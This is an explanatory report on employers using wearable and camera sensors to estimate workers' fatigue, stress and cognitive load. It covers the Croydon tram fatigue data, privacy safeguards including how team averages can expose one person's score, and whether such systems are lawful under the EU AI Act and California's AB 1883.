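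In Croydon, the operator counted 382 fatigue events in the 11 months to February 2019 and 167 in the ten months to January 2020, a fall from about 35 a month to 17. (Seeing Machines now reports an 86 per cent reduction in fatigue-related incidents.) The cameras were running in both periods, so the alarm alone can't explain the fall. The operator had redesigned its work schedules between the two periods, partly using the data, which is a point in favour of employer access. It also reported that no safety incident had followed a Guardian alert. However, the tramway had added automatic braking at 13 high-risk places, speed warnings and better signs, so nobody can say how much of any improvement in safety came from the cameras.

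A single operator may have too few accidents to show whether a device prevents them. The risk assessment for Croydon put the frequency of a tram overturning at 0.008 a year, or once in 125 years. Even a device that halved that risk could run for decades without anyone being able to prove it. Large truck fleets have enough crashes for a test. Higginson and colleagues recommended a national database in which companies would pool their fatigue data, and linking it to crash records would do much to show whether the devices work.

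The argument for employer access is weaker at the insurer. An overloaded handler may make a mistake in a letter, but a colleague can usually correct it the next day. She can also stop work immediately, whereas a lorry driver on a motorway must first find somewhere safe to park. Fatigue devices also detect a well-defined event, a person falling asleep. Cognitive load has no equivalent event, and much of it is a normal part of skilled work.

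### What monitoring does to workers

In a dissertation on electronic monitoring, Siegel writes that earlier psychological research found mostly negative effects on employees' well-being and attitudes to work, but positive effects on performance. The performance gain is more suspect than the other findings because people who know what their employer counts can produce more of it. For example, an insurer that counts letters may get more letters of lower quality.

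In a review by Ravid and colleagues, cited in Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance*, monitoring tended to harm job satisfaction more when employers used it for punishment. Continuous or unpredictable monitoring is also associated with worse attitudes. A watch that takes readings all day monitors continuously, so letting the employer see those readings would risk worsening workers' attitudes from the start.

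Fear can also make the data less reliable. EU-OSHA notes that some workers refuse to wear the headband or wear it incorrectly, which has this effect. In December 2017, ASLEF said that Croydon's tram drivers were still too afraid of discipline to admit mistakes or fatigue, or even to report sick, according to Inside Croydon's *Tram drivers fear being disciplined if they report mistakes* (2017). If workers hide their tiredness because they fear punishment, an employer that responds by adding sensors gives them one more thing to fear. Seeing Machines, which sells the Guardian cameras, says that the drivers have since come to regard Guardian as a wellbeing tool. That would be an achievement, but the claim would be more convincing if it came from the union.

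Sensing emotion could itself add to a worker's burden. The California committee describes call-centre software that grades calls and coaches workers during them to sound happier or more empathetic. Psychologists call the effort of displaying the right feeling emotional labour. The handler already does some of it when a claimant shouts at her. She can control her voice fairly well, but her pulse and sweat glands much less. If the insurer could see those readings, she would have a reason to try to be calm as well as sound calm, perhaps by slowing her breathing or skipping her coffee, while also working out what the policy covers. That effort would take up mental capacity, so trying to appear calm could increase her cognitive load, though this prediction would need testing in a real call centre. Showing the readings only to her would remove that reason to manage them.

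### Cognitive liberty and the pay talks

The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues for a right to cognitive liberty. In Gelman's account of her 2023 book, *The Battle for Your Brain*, this right would protect a person's private thoughts, freedom of thought and self-determination over their own brain and mind. Farahany worries less about a hard hat that checks whether a driver is awake than about somebody using the same signal for another purpose, as in her scenario of pay talks with earbuds.

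Suppose the insurer would raise the handler's pay by up to 5 per cent and she would settle for 2. Neither knows the other's limit, so they bargain and might end up at 3.5. Now suppose the manager opens with 2 per cent and can see from her earbuds that she is satisfied, so he has no reason to go higher. On a salary of £30,000, the difference between 2 and 3.5 per cent is £450 a year. The result looks unfair even though she may have agreed to wear the earbuds, attend the meeting and accept the rise. Farahany remarks that even a committed libertarian who believes in freedom of contract would question it. Each side in a negotiation normally gets some protection from being able to hide its limit, but the earbuds take that protection away from the handler.

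Monitoring a handler's brain rhythms through earbuds differs from the face-reading that negotiators have always done. The handler can keep a straight face and can study the manager's face in return. But nobody chooses their alpha and theta rhythms, as Gelman points out, and the handler can't read the manager's because the manager isn't wearing earbuds.

A better objection is that the technology may not work. Heart and skin signals mostly show arousal, which a good offer and an insulting one could both produce, and EEG findings conflict even on cognitive load. But a manager who trusts the reading will act on it even if it is wrong, so the handler could lose money either way. If the reading is wrong, though, the harm comes from a bad measurement and her thoughts stay as private as before. The example is a good reason to set rules before such devices improve, but weaker evidence of what today's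 devices can do.

Self-determination presumably also includes a worker's freedom to wear a watch with sensors because she finds it useful. If so, cognitive liberty supports keeping the readings from people who have power over her, but gives little support to banning the devices. At a minimum, the sensors should switch off during appraisals, pay talks and disciplinary meetings.

### What each safeguard leaves open

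Computing the estimate on the handler's phone keeps her heartbeat data off the insurer's servers. This protection is weak when the insurer owns the phone, because the insurer's administrators can install software, copy backups or switch on uploads. Even on her own phone, a vendor update can change what data the app sends. Someone independent should check the app's network traffic after each update, though this work is tedious and easy to skip.

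The headband sends only a serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud, so EU-OSHA's case study treats users' data as fully protected. A hacker would learn little from this data, but the employer can match serial numbers to names and rank people by fatigue level. If the handler's phone sent the assistant a label every five minutes, it would send 96 a day and about 21,000 in a working year. A manager could count the ones marked "high" in a spreadsheet within seconds. The assistant should therefore use the label without logging it.

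Deleting readings after a day limits how far back anyone can look. It doesn't stop a manager from watching them live, and it doesn't delete a note he has made in a worker's appraisal. Exports and screenshots also survive, and once a legal dispute begins, a company may have to keep whatever it still holds. Deletion can also deprive the worker of evidence that she was overworked. She could keep her own copy, but a court might order her to hand it over.

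**Giving the employer no access** to the sensor data is the strongest of the six safeguards, because a manager can't misuse data he never receives. He can still infer a fair amount from the chat logs, though, or ask the worker to show him her phone. Vendors also have a reason to weaken this safeguard, since the employer is usually their customer. In World Coal's *SmartCap fatigue monitoring solution*, the vendor's operations manager promoted the idea of one person in Brisbane monitoring operators in every Australian state in real time. The insurer's contract should forbid the vendor from offering such a view, including as a paid extra later. The drawback of this safeguard is that the insurer also can't see when it is overworking people.

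A ban on using sensor data for discipline would leave gaps, because a manager can pass someone over for promotion or give her the dullest claims without calling it discipline. In Croydon, the operator used Guardian data to find drivers with "greater support needs" and also managed fatigue events through performance procedures, so a driver might reasonably wonder where support ends and discipline begins. Requiring human review isn't enough either, because a person who believes a bad score will approve a bad decision. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that one of the laws the state's governor signed in autumn 2026 has this kind of requirement, and stops managers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight. A better rule would exclude the data from every decision about an individual, including pay, promotion, hours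 and the allocation of work.

**Agreement with workers' representatives.** Croydon's unions went from a strike ballot to an agreed procedure, so they evidently had some influence over how the operator used the data. Representatives can notice a new use of the data that no single worker would see. But they bargain for the majority and might accept individual follow-up of the few drivers with the most alarms in return for better rosters for everyone. Many offices have no union or works council. EU-OSHA reports that the headband's developer encourages employers to put their assurances in writing. Such promises protect workers better if the representatives can inspect the access logs and veto any new use.

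The handler should be protected first by the system's design, with her own phone doing the processing and the insurer storing no readings or labels. Rules about conduct come second, because managers are most tempted to break them when a team is behind on its claims or someone has made an expensive mistake.

### How an average gives one person away

The insurer may reply that it wants only team averages, which sound harmless. Suppose the load estimate runs from 0 to 100 and the dashboard shows that the handler's team of six averages 50. The manager then filters her out, and the other five average 46. The six scores must add up to 300 and the five to 230, so

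$$6\times 50-5\times 46=300-230=70$$

Her score is 70, though the dashboard has never shown an individual score. In general, if n people average A and the n − 1 without her average B, her score is nA − (n − 1)B.

Many dashboards do not show averages for very small groups. A minimum of five people would not help here, because the team meets it with or without the worker. Removing the filter that lets the manager exclude her helps more, but he can still compare the team's average when she is at work with its average when she is on holiday. This gives a less exact estimate of her score, because her colleagues' scores also change from week to week, and each one-point change in their average shifts the estimate by five points. Comparing the averages over several absences would improve the estimate.

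Rounding protects her only if it is coarse:

| The dashboard rounds to | Averages displayed | Her score could be |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 50 and 46 | 70 |
| The nearest whole number | 50 and 46 | 64.5 to 75.5 |
| The nearest five | 50 and 45 | 47.5 to 100 |
| The nearest ten | 50 and 50 | Anything from 0 to 100 |

A single team average can also reveal something about each member if it is extreme. If six people average 95 out of 100, their scores add up to 570. Five of them can contribute at most 500, so nobody scored below 70.

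A more rigorous method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published figure so that no one person's data affect it much. It works poorly for small teams. In a team of six, changing one person's score from 0 to 100 moves the average by nearly 17 points, and noise large enough to hide that would also hide most of what the manager wants to know. Among 500 employees, the same change moves the average by only 0.2 points, which a little noise or rounding to a whole number would hide.

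So the insurer could publish one rounded figure for the whole company with little risk to anyone, but it can't get a figure for a team of six that is both precise and private. If it wants to know whether that team has too much work, it can count the open claims per handler or ask the handlers.

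## Checking whether the use is lawful

An insurer could build in all these safeguards and still break the law by estimating its employees' cognitive load. In the EU, the legality of such estimates depends on whether cognitive load counts as an emotion, which the legislation leaves open. In California, it also depends on whether a sweat sensor on the wrist collects information about the nervous system. These rules apply in addition to data protection law, under which an employee's consent is seldom valid.

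### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the company that sells the system and the employer that uses it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article has no exception for consent, so a claims handler can't make a banned system legal by agreeing to it.

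The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. It published a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The details here follow the February draft, so anyone who needs the exact wording will need the adopted version. Neither version binds the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

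The AI Act's ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the Act defines such data broadly. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require that the data allow someone to be identified, and the Commission's examples include heartbeats, EEG, posture and typing rhythm. An insurer therefore can't avoid the ban by replacing the handler's watch with software that infers frustration from her typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers mood only from the words she writes, or a button she presses to get short answers, which involves no inference.

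"Workplace" is just as broad and includes virtual workspaces, cars and temporary sites. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

### Fatigue, stress and the two exceptions

Recital 18, in the Act's preamble, gives 11 examples of emotions, including anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers as an example. Software that registers a smile or a raised voice is also outside the definition, unless it infers how the person feels.

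The Commission says that health and safety do not justify general monitoring of stress at work, and that a workplace system for detecting burnout or depression would remain illegal. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. Helping an employee with autism can qualify as therapeutic use, but an employer can't call a system medical just because it measures wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction.

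"Safety" means protecting life and health, and the Commission excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. Preventing mistakes in insurance claims presumably would not qualify either.

In an example close to the handler's situation, the Commission says employers may not use AI devices or "digital assistants" to measure boredom, or anxiety based on stress levels, unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals. It would be hard to find such a danger in a claims office. Even where one exists, the employer must check for less intrusive methods, limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary and keep the data out of performance reviews.

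### Is cognitive load an emotion?

Recital 18 names cognitive load neither as an emotion nor as a physical state, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover inferring cognitive load. Someone can be under heavy cognitive load while feeling cheerful, angry or no particular emotion. The recital's examples of emotions are all feelings. It excludes fatigue, even though fatigue is partly mental and software infers it from many of the same signals as cognitive load. The Commission also accepts that a university may track students' gaze during an online exam, provided the software does not infer emotions.

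The EU directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026, also supports this reading. It bars platforms such as delivery apps from processing data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state", and cognitive load fits easily under "psychological state". The same legislators passed both laws in 2024, but used only the word "emotions" in the AI Act. Courts also tend to be cautious about broadly interpreting a rule that carries heavy fines.

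The Commission's view supports a broad reading, since it gives "emotions" a wide meaning and treats the recital's list as incomplete. A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". The Commission considers it illegal for a school to use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, which seem no more emotional than cognitive load. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) likewise counts products that monitor workers' attention, concentration and energy levels as workplace emotion technologies.

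The science also makes the narrow reading harder to defend. Heart and skin signals mostly show arousal, and the Commission says detecting "emotional arousal" would bring exam software within the ban. A model trained on overall NASA-TLX scores also learns partly from ratings of frustration. The reasons for the ban apply to load estimates too, which are often unreliable and hard for employees to refuse.

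The narrow reading fits the wording of the Act better, but the broad one fits the Commission's examples, which regulators are likely to consult. The outcome may depend on how the builder makes and sells the product. A builder has a reasonable case if the model was trained only on ratings of mental demand, but a very weak one if it was trained on labels for stress.

A builder could also test whether the estimate tracks cognitive load or emotion. Handlers would work on some claims that are difficult but calm and others that are easy but upsetting. If the estimate rises more when a claimant shouts about a simple windscreen claim than when two surveyors' reports contradict each other, the software is detecting emotion, even if it is labelled as measuring cognitive load. Passing this test would not guarantee that the system is legal, so the builder should still ask the national regulator for a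 written view before selling it.

### Duties to inform people and duties for high-risk systems

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks earlier. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's note, points out that informing people does not make a banned use lawful. At work, the duty therefore mainly affects systems allowed on medical or safety grounds and those aimed at customers, such as software that detects anger in a caller's voice.

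If cognitive load isn't an emotion, Article 50(3) does not apply to the handler's load estimate. Data protection law would still require the insurer to tell her about the estimate.

The Act also classes some systems as high-risk and allows them only if they meet strict requirements. These include emotion recognition that the ban does not cover, and AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A dashboard of cognitive load could therefore be high-risk even on the narrow reading.

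Keeping the result private does not change whether a system counts as emotion recognition. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a smartwatch that infers whether its wearer is sad, curious or bored counts even if only the wearer sees the results.

An amendment to the AI Act gives companies until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to meet the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The ban on inferring emotions at work remains in force.

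The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, and employers must normally retain the logs they control for at least six months. This could conflict with the safeguard of using the handler's load label without storing it. A builder might satisfy both by logging software versions and sensor faults but not the labels, though a regulator might want more logged.

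### What California's AB 1883 bans

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, the final version filed with the state. The text sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026.

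The law forbids employers to use AI-based workplace surveillance tools for either of two purposes:

- recognising, inferring or predicting an employee's emotional state
- collecting neural data.

A "workplace surveillance tool" can be almost any device that collects data about employees by means other than a person watching them directly. The definition does not depend on whether a manager sees the results, so a watch the insurer supplied to the handler could qualify even if all the readings stayed on her phone. As in the EU, the ban has no exception for consent.

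Under the law's broad but awkwardly worded safety clause, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two banned uses. The clause most naturally means that a real safety tool is legal even if it collects neural data, because the words "to ensure safety" would otherwise add nothing. On a stricter reading, it only confirms that ordinary safety tools remain legal. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the law does not define safety, require the employer to consider less intrusive methods or restrict later uses of the data.

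Another exemption covers developing aircraft for US airspace and products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract covers the work and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. A defence contractor therefore can't rely on this exemption to monitor staff in an unrelated office.

### Penalties and enforcement

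California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883. They can ask a court to stop the practice and can seek punitive damages, legal costs and a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The text has no rule for counting violations. If an employer unlawfully monitored 500 people and each person counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000. If each working day counted as a violation, monitoring one person for 220 days could cost the employer up to $110,000.

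What employees can do themselves is less clear. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says the bill lets them sue. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says amendments removed this right, and the enforcement clause in the final text supports the association. But another clause lists employees among those who "may recover a penalty", so lawyers may still argue over whether employees can sue. Employees may also try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers seek civil penalties for many breaches of the state's labour code.

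An earlier version of the bill, dated 18 May 2026, banned inferences from a worker's gait and inferences about whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity, which would include joining a union, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). The digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators later dropped both bans. Some summaries still describe the older text. For example, the summary that GovBuddy places above the final version lists gait among the banned inferences.

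### Does a sweat sensor collect neural data?

AB 1883 defines neural data as information generated by measuring activity in an employee's "central or peripheral nervous system", but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves outside them, including those that run to the heart and sweat glands.

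EEG most clearly fits the definition, because its electrodes pick up the electrical activity of brain cells. The law firm note *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (Barnes & Thornburg) says the definition extends the bill beyond cameras and location tracking to newer forms of neurotechnology.

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is harder to classify. Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, so a change in skin conductance is strong evidence that those nerves have been active. The law also covers the peripheral nervous system, which suggests that the legislature meant to include more than brain recordings. But the sensor measures the skin, and any information about the nerves is inferred from sweat, which seems to be the kind of inference the exclusion describes.

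The case for including heart rate is weaker. The heart has its own pacemaker, and nerves only speed it up or slow it down. The case for heart rate variability is a little stronger, because researchers use one measure of it, RMSSD, as a sign of vagus nerve activity. But software calculates RMSSD from the times between beats, so any conclusion about the nerve is still an inference.

The exclusion probably keeps both EDA and heart data outside the definition. Read literally, it might also exclude fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen in the brain rather than nerve cell activity. A court might hesitate to rule that a brain-monitoring headband collects no neural data, and its reasoning for including fNIRS could then extend to EDA. Advertising also matters, because a vendor that promises to "read your nervous system" will find it harder to argue later that its wristband measures only sweat.

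The ban on inferring emotional states applies to the readings even if they are not neural data. AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state", so the question about cognitive load arises again in California. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), a consultancy's note, says that the law targets tools intended to measure whether employees are concentrating, tired or stressed. The statute mentions none of these states. Stress probably counts as an emotional state, but tiredness and concentration are much more doubtful.

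### Arguments over AB 1883

Supporters say employers have faced almost no limits on using such technology. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. She called the new laws a breakthrough but said much more remained to be done. The trade publication HRKatha reports that the debate centred on how to ban unreliable emotion detection and the collection of neural data without restricting other safety tools. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader proposal on automated decisions at work, so a narrow bill may have been the only kind he would sign.

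The California Farm Bureau objected that AB 1883 would severely restrict safety and management tools, including software that monitors productivity or access to worksites. The California Hospital Association also opposed the bill. The Farm Bureau's objection is hard to reconcile with the final text, which allows an employer to count minutes "off task" or log every door someone opens, as long as the tool does not infer emotions or collect neural data. The law does little for workers who worry mostly about productivity or access monitoring.

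Opponents could make a stronger case about the law's effect on voluntary use. Suppose a handler has a disability that makes it hard to notice strain, and she asks the insurer for an EEG headband whose readings only she can see. The law appears to forbid the insurer from providing one unless the insurer can show that the headband ensures safety. A narrow exception for devices under the worker's sole control would have solved this problem, though employers might have tried to exploit it.

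### Disability law, Illinois, Colorado and the UK

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may require a current employee to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, although employees may take part in voluntary health programmes. The federal agency that enforces the Act has long treated measuring someone's physiological response to a task as one sign that a test is medical. A compulsory watch that records heart rate during claims work could therefore be a medical examination, particularly if its readings can reveal a heart disorder. As under the GDPR, the button would make it hard for the insurer to show that the watch is necessary.

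Illinois law requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, or scans of hand or face geometry, and people can sue over violations. The law does not list heart rate or skin conductance, but it might cover a webcam that maps the handler's face. Illinois also limits the use of AI to analyse video interviews, according to HRKatha.

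Colorado's privacy law treats neural data as sensitive, but it does not protect people acting as employees, so it gives the handler little help against the insurer. The state also passed a broader law on AI in important decisions, including employment decisions, but then postponed it. Employers there should check which version is in force.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU ban. A British insurer has to justify the monitoring under data protection law, and the ICO expects the monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. If it is likely to pose a high risk to workers, the insurer must assess the impact before starting. The ICO put its guidance under review after a new data law passed in June 2025, so employers should look for the latest version.

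### Four systems under EU and California law

The table covers only the AI Act's ban and AB 1883. A system that complies with both can still be illegal under data protection or disability law.

| System | EU ban on inferring emotions | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness alarm for drivers | Does not apply | Legal with a camera, and probably legal with EEG |
| Stress dashboard for managers | Illegal | Very probably illegal |
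| Load estimate seen only by the worker's assistant | Unsettled | Probably legal with a watch, probably illegal with EEG |
| Cushion that prompts her to sit up | Does not apply | Legal |

**The drowsiness alarm** is outside the EU ban because fatigue is a physical state. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission says that a car system that watches a driver's eyes and posture for signs of drowsiness is not high-risk emotion recognition. If an employer also used the alerts to evaluate drivers, the system could become high-risk under the rules on employment. In California, a camera collects no neural data, and drowsiness is hardly an emotional state. An EEG headband does collect neural data, so its legality depends on the safety clause, which fits an alarm that wakes a driver well but doesn't cover later use of the recordings to decide who gets promoted.

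**The stress dashboard** is the clearest violation. The Commission rejects general stress monitoring at work, and showing managers only team averages probably would not make it lawful, because the software must still infer each person's stress to calculate the average. The Commission considers it illegal to monitor the emotional tone of teams from their video calls, even to prevent conflict. Renaming the score "cognitive load" would not change what the software infers. In California, the employer could argue that stress is a bodily reaction and not an emotional state, but that argument is weak for a product sold to show managers how their staff feel.

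SB 947, the new California law on human oversight of discipline and dismissal, may also apply to managers who act on such scores. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system for such a decision, a person must corroborate it with other relevant information. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives the law's start date as 1 July 2027.

**The load estimate for the assistant** is the hardest case in the EU. If cognitive load counts as an emotion, keeping the estimate private is not enough to make it lawful, as the smartwatch example shows. However, the Commission allows call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training, provided that the results never reach HR and have no effect on the employment relationship. A load estimate that stays on the handler's phone is similar in that the employer has no access to it. But the assistant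 uses the estimate during ordinary work, and the Commission does not explain how far the training example extends.

In California, estimating cognitive load with a watch is probably legal, because cognitive load is not obviously an emotional state, and heart and skin readings are probably not neural data. If the insurer supplied an EEG headband instead, it would be collecting neural data, and the safety clause would be hard to apply to claims work.

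The insurer's position is stronger in both places if the handler buys the watch herself, runs the estimate on her own phone and passes on only a preference for short answers, because the insurer is then arguably not using the system. Some problems remain in the EU, where the AI Act exempts purely personal use of AI but not professional use. A vendor that markets the software for offices would also remain responsible for selling it. Until a regulator or court gives a clearer answer, an insurer in the EU should use only the button and the task data.

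**The cushion** is legal under both laws if it only recognises how she is sitting and suggests a change. The AI Act excludes the mere detection of movements and gestures, and AB 1883 does not restrict posture data. The abandoned ban on inferences from gait concerned how people walk, so it probably would not have covered the cushion either.

A software update could change that. If the cushion began to infer boredom from fidgeting, it would fall under the EU ban and probably California's. If it sorted workers by signs of a back disorder, the EU might classify it as high-risk for a different reason, because it would be using biometric data to infer their health. The Commission's draft gives a similar example of software that detects early signs of disease from patients' gait. The insurer should therefore have every new feature checked before switching it on, even if the cushion itself stays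 the same.
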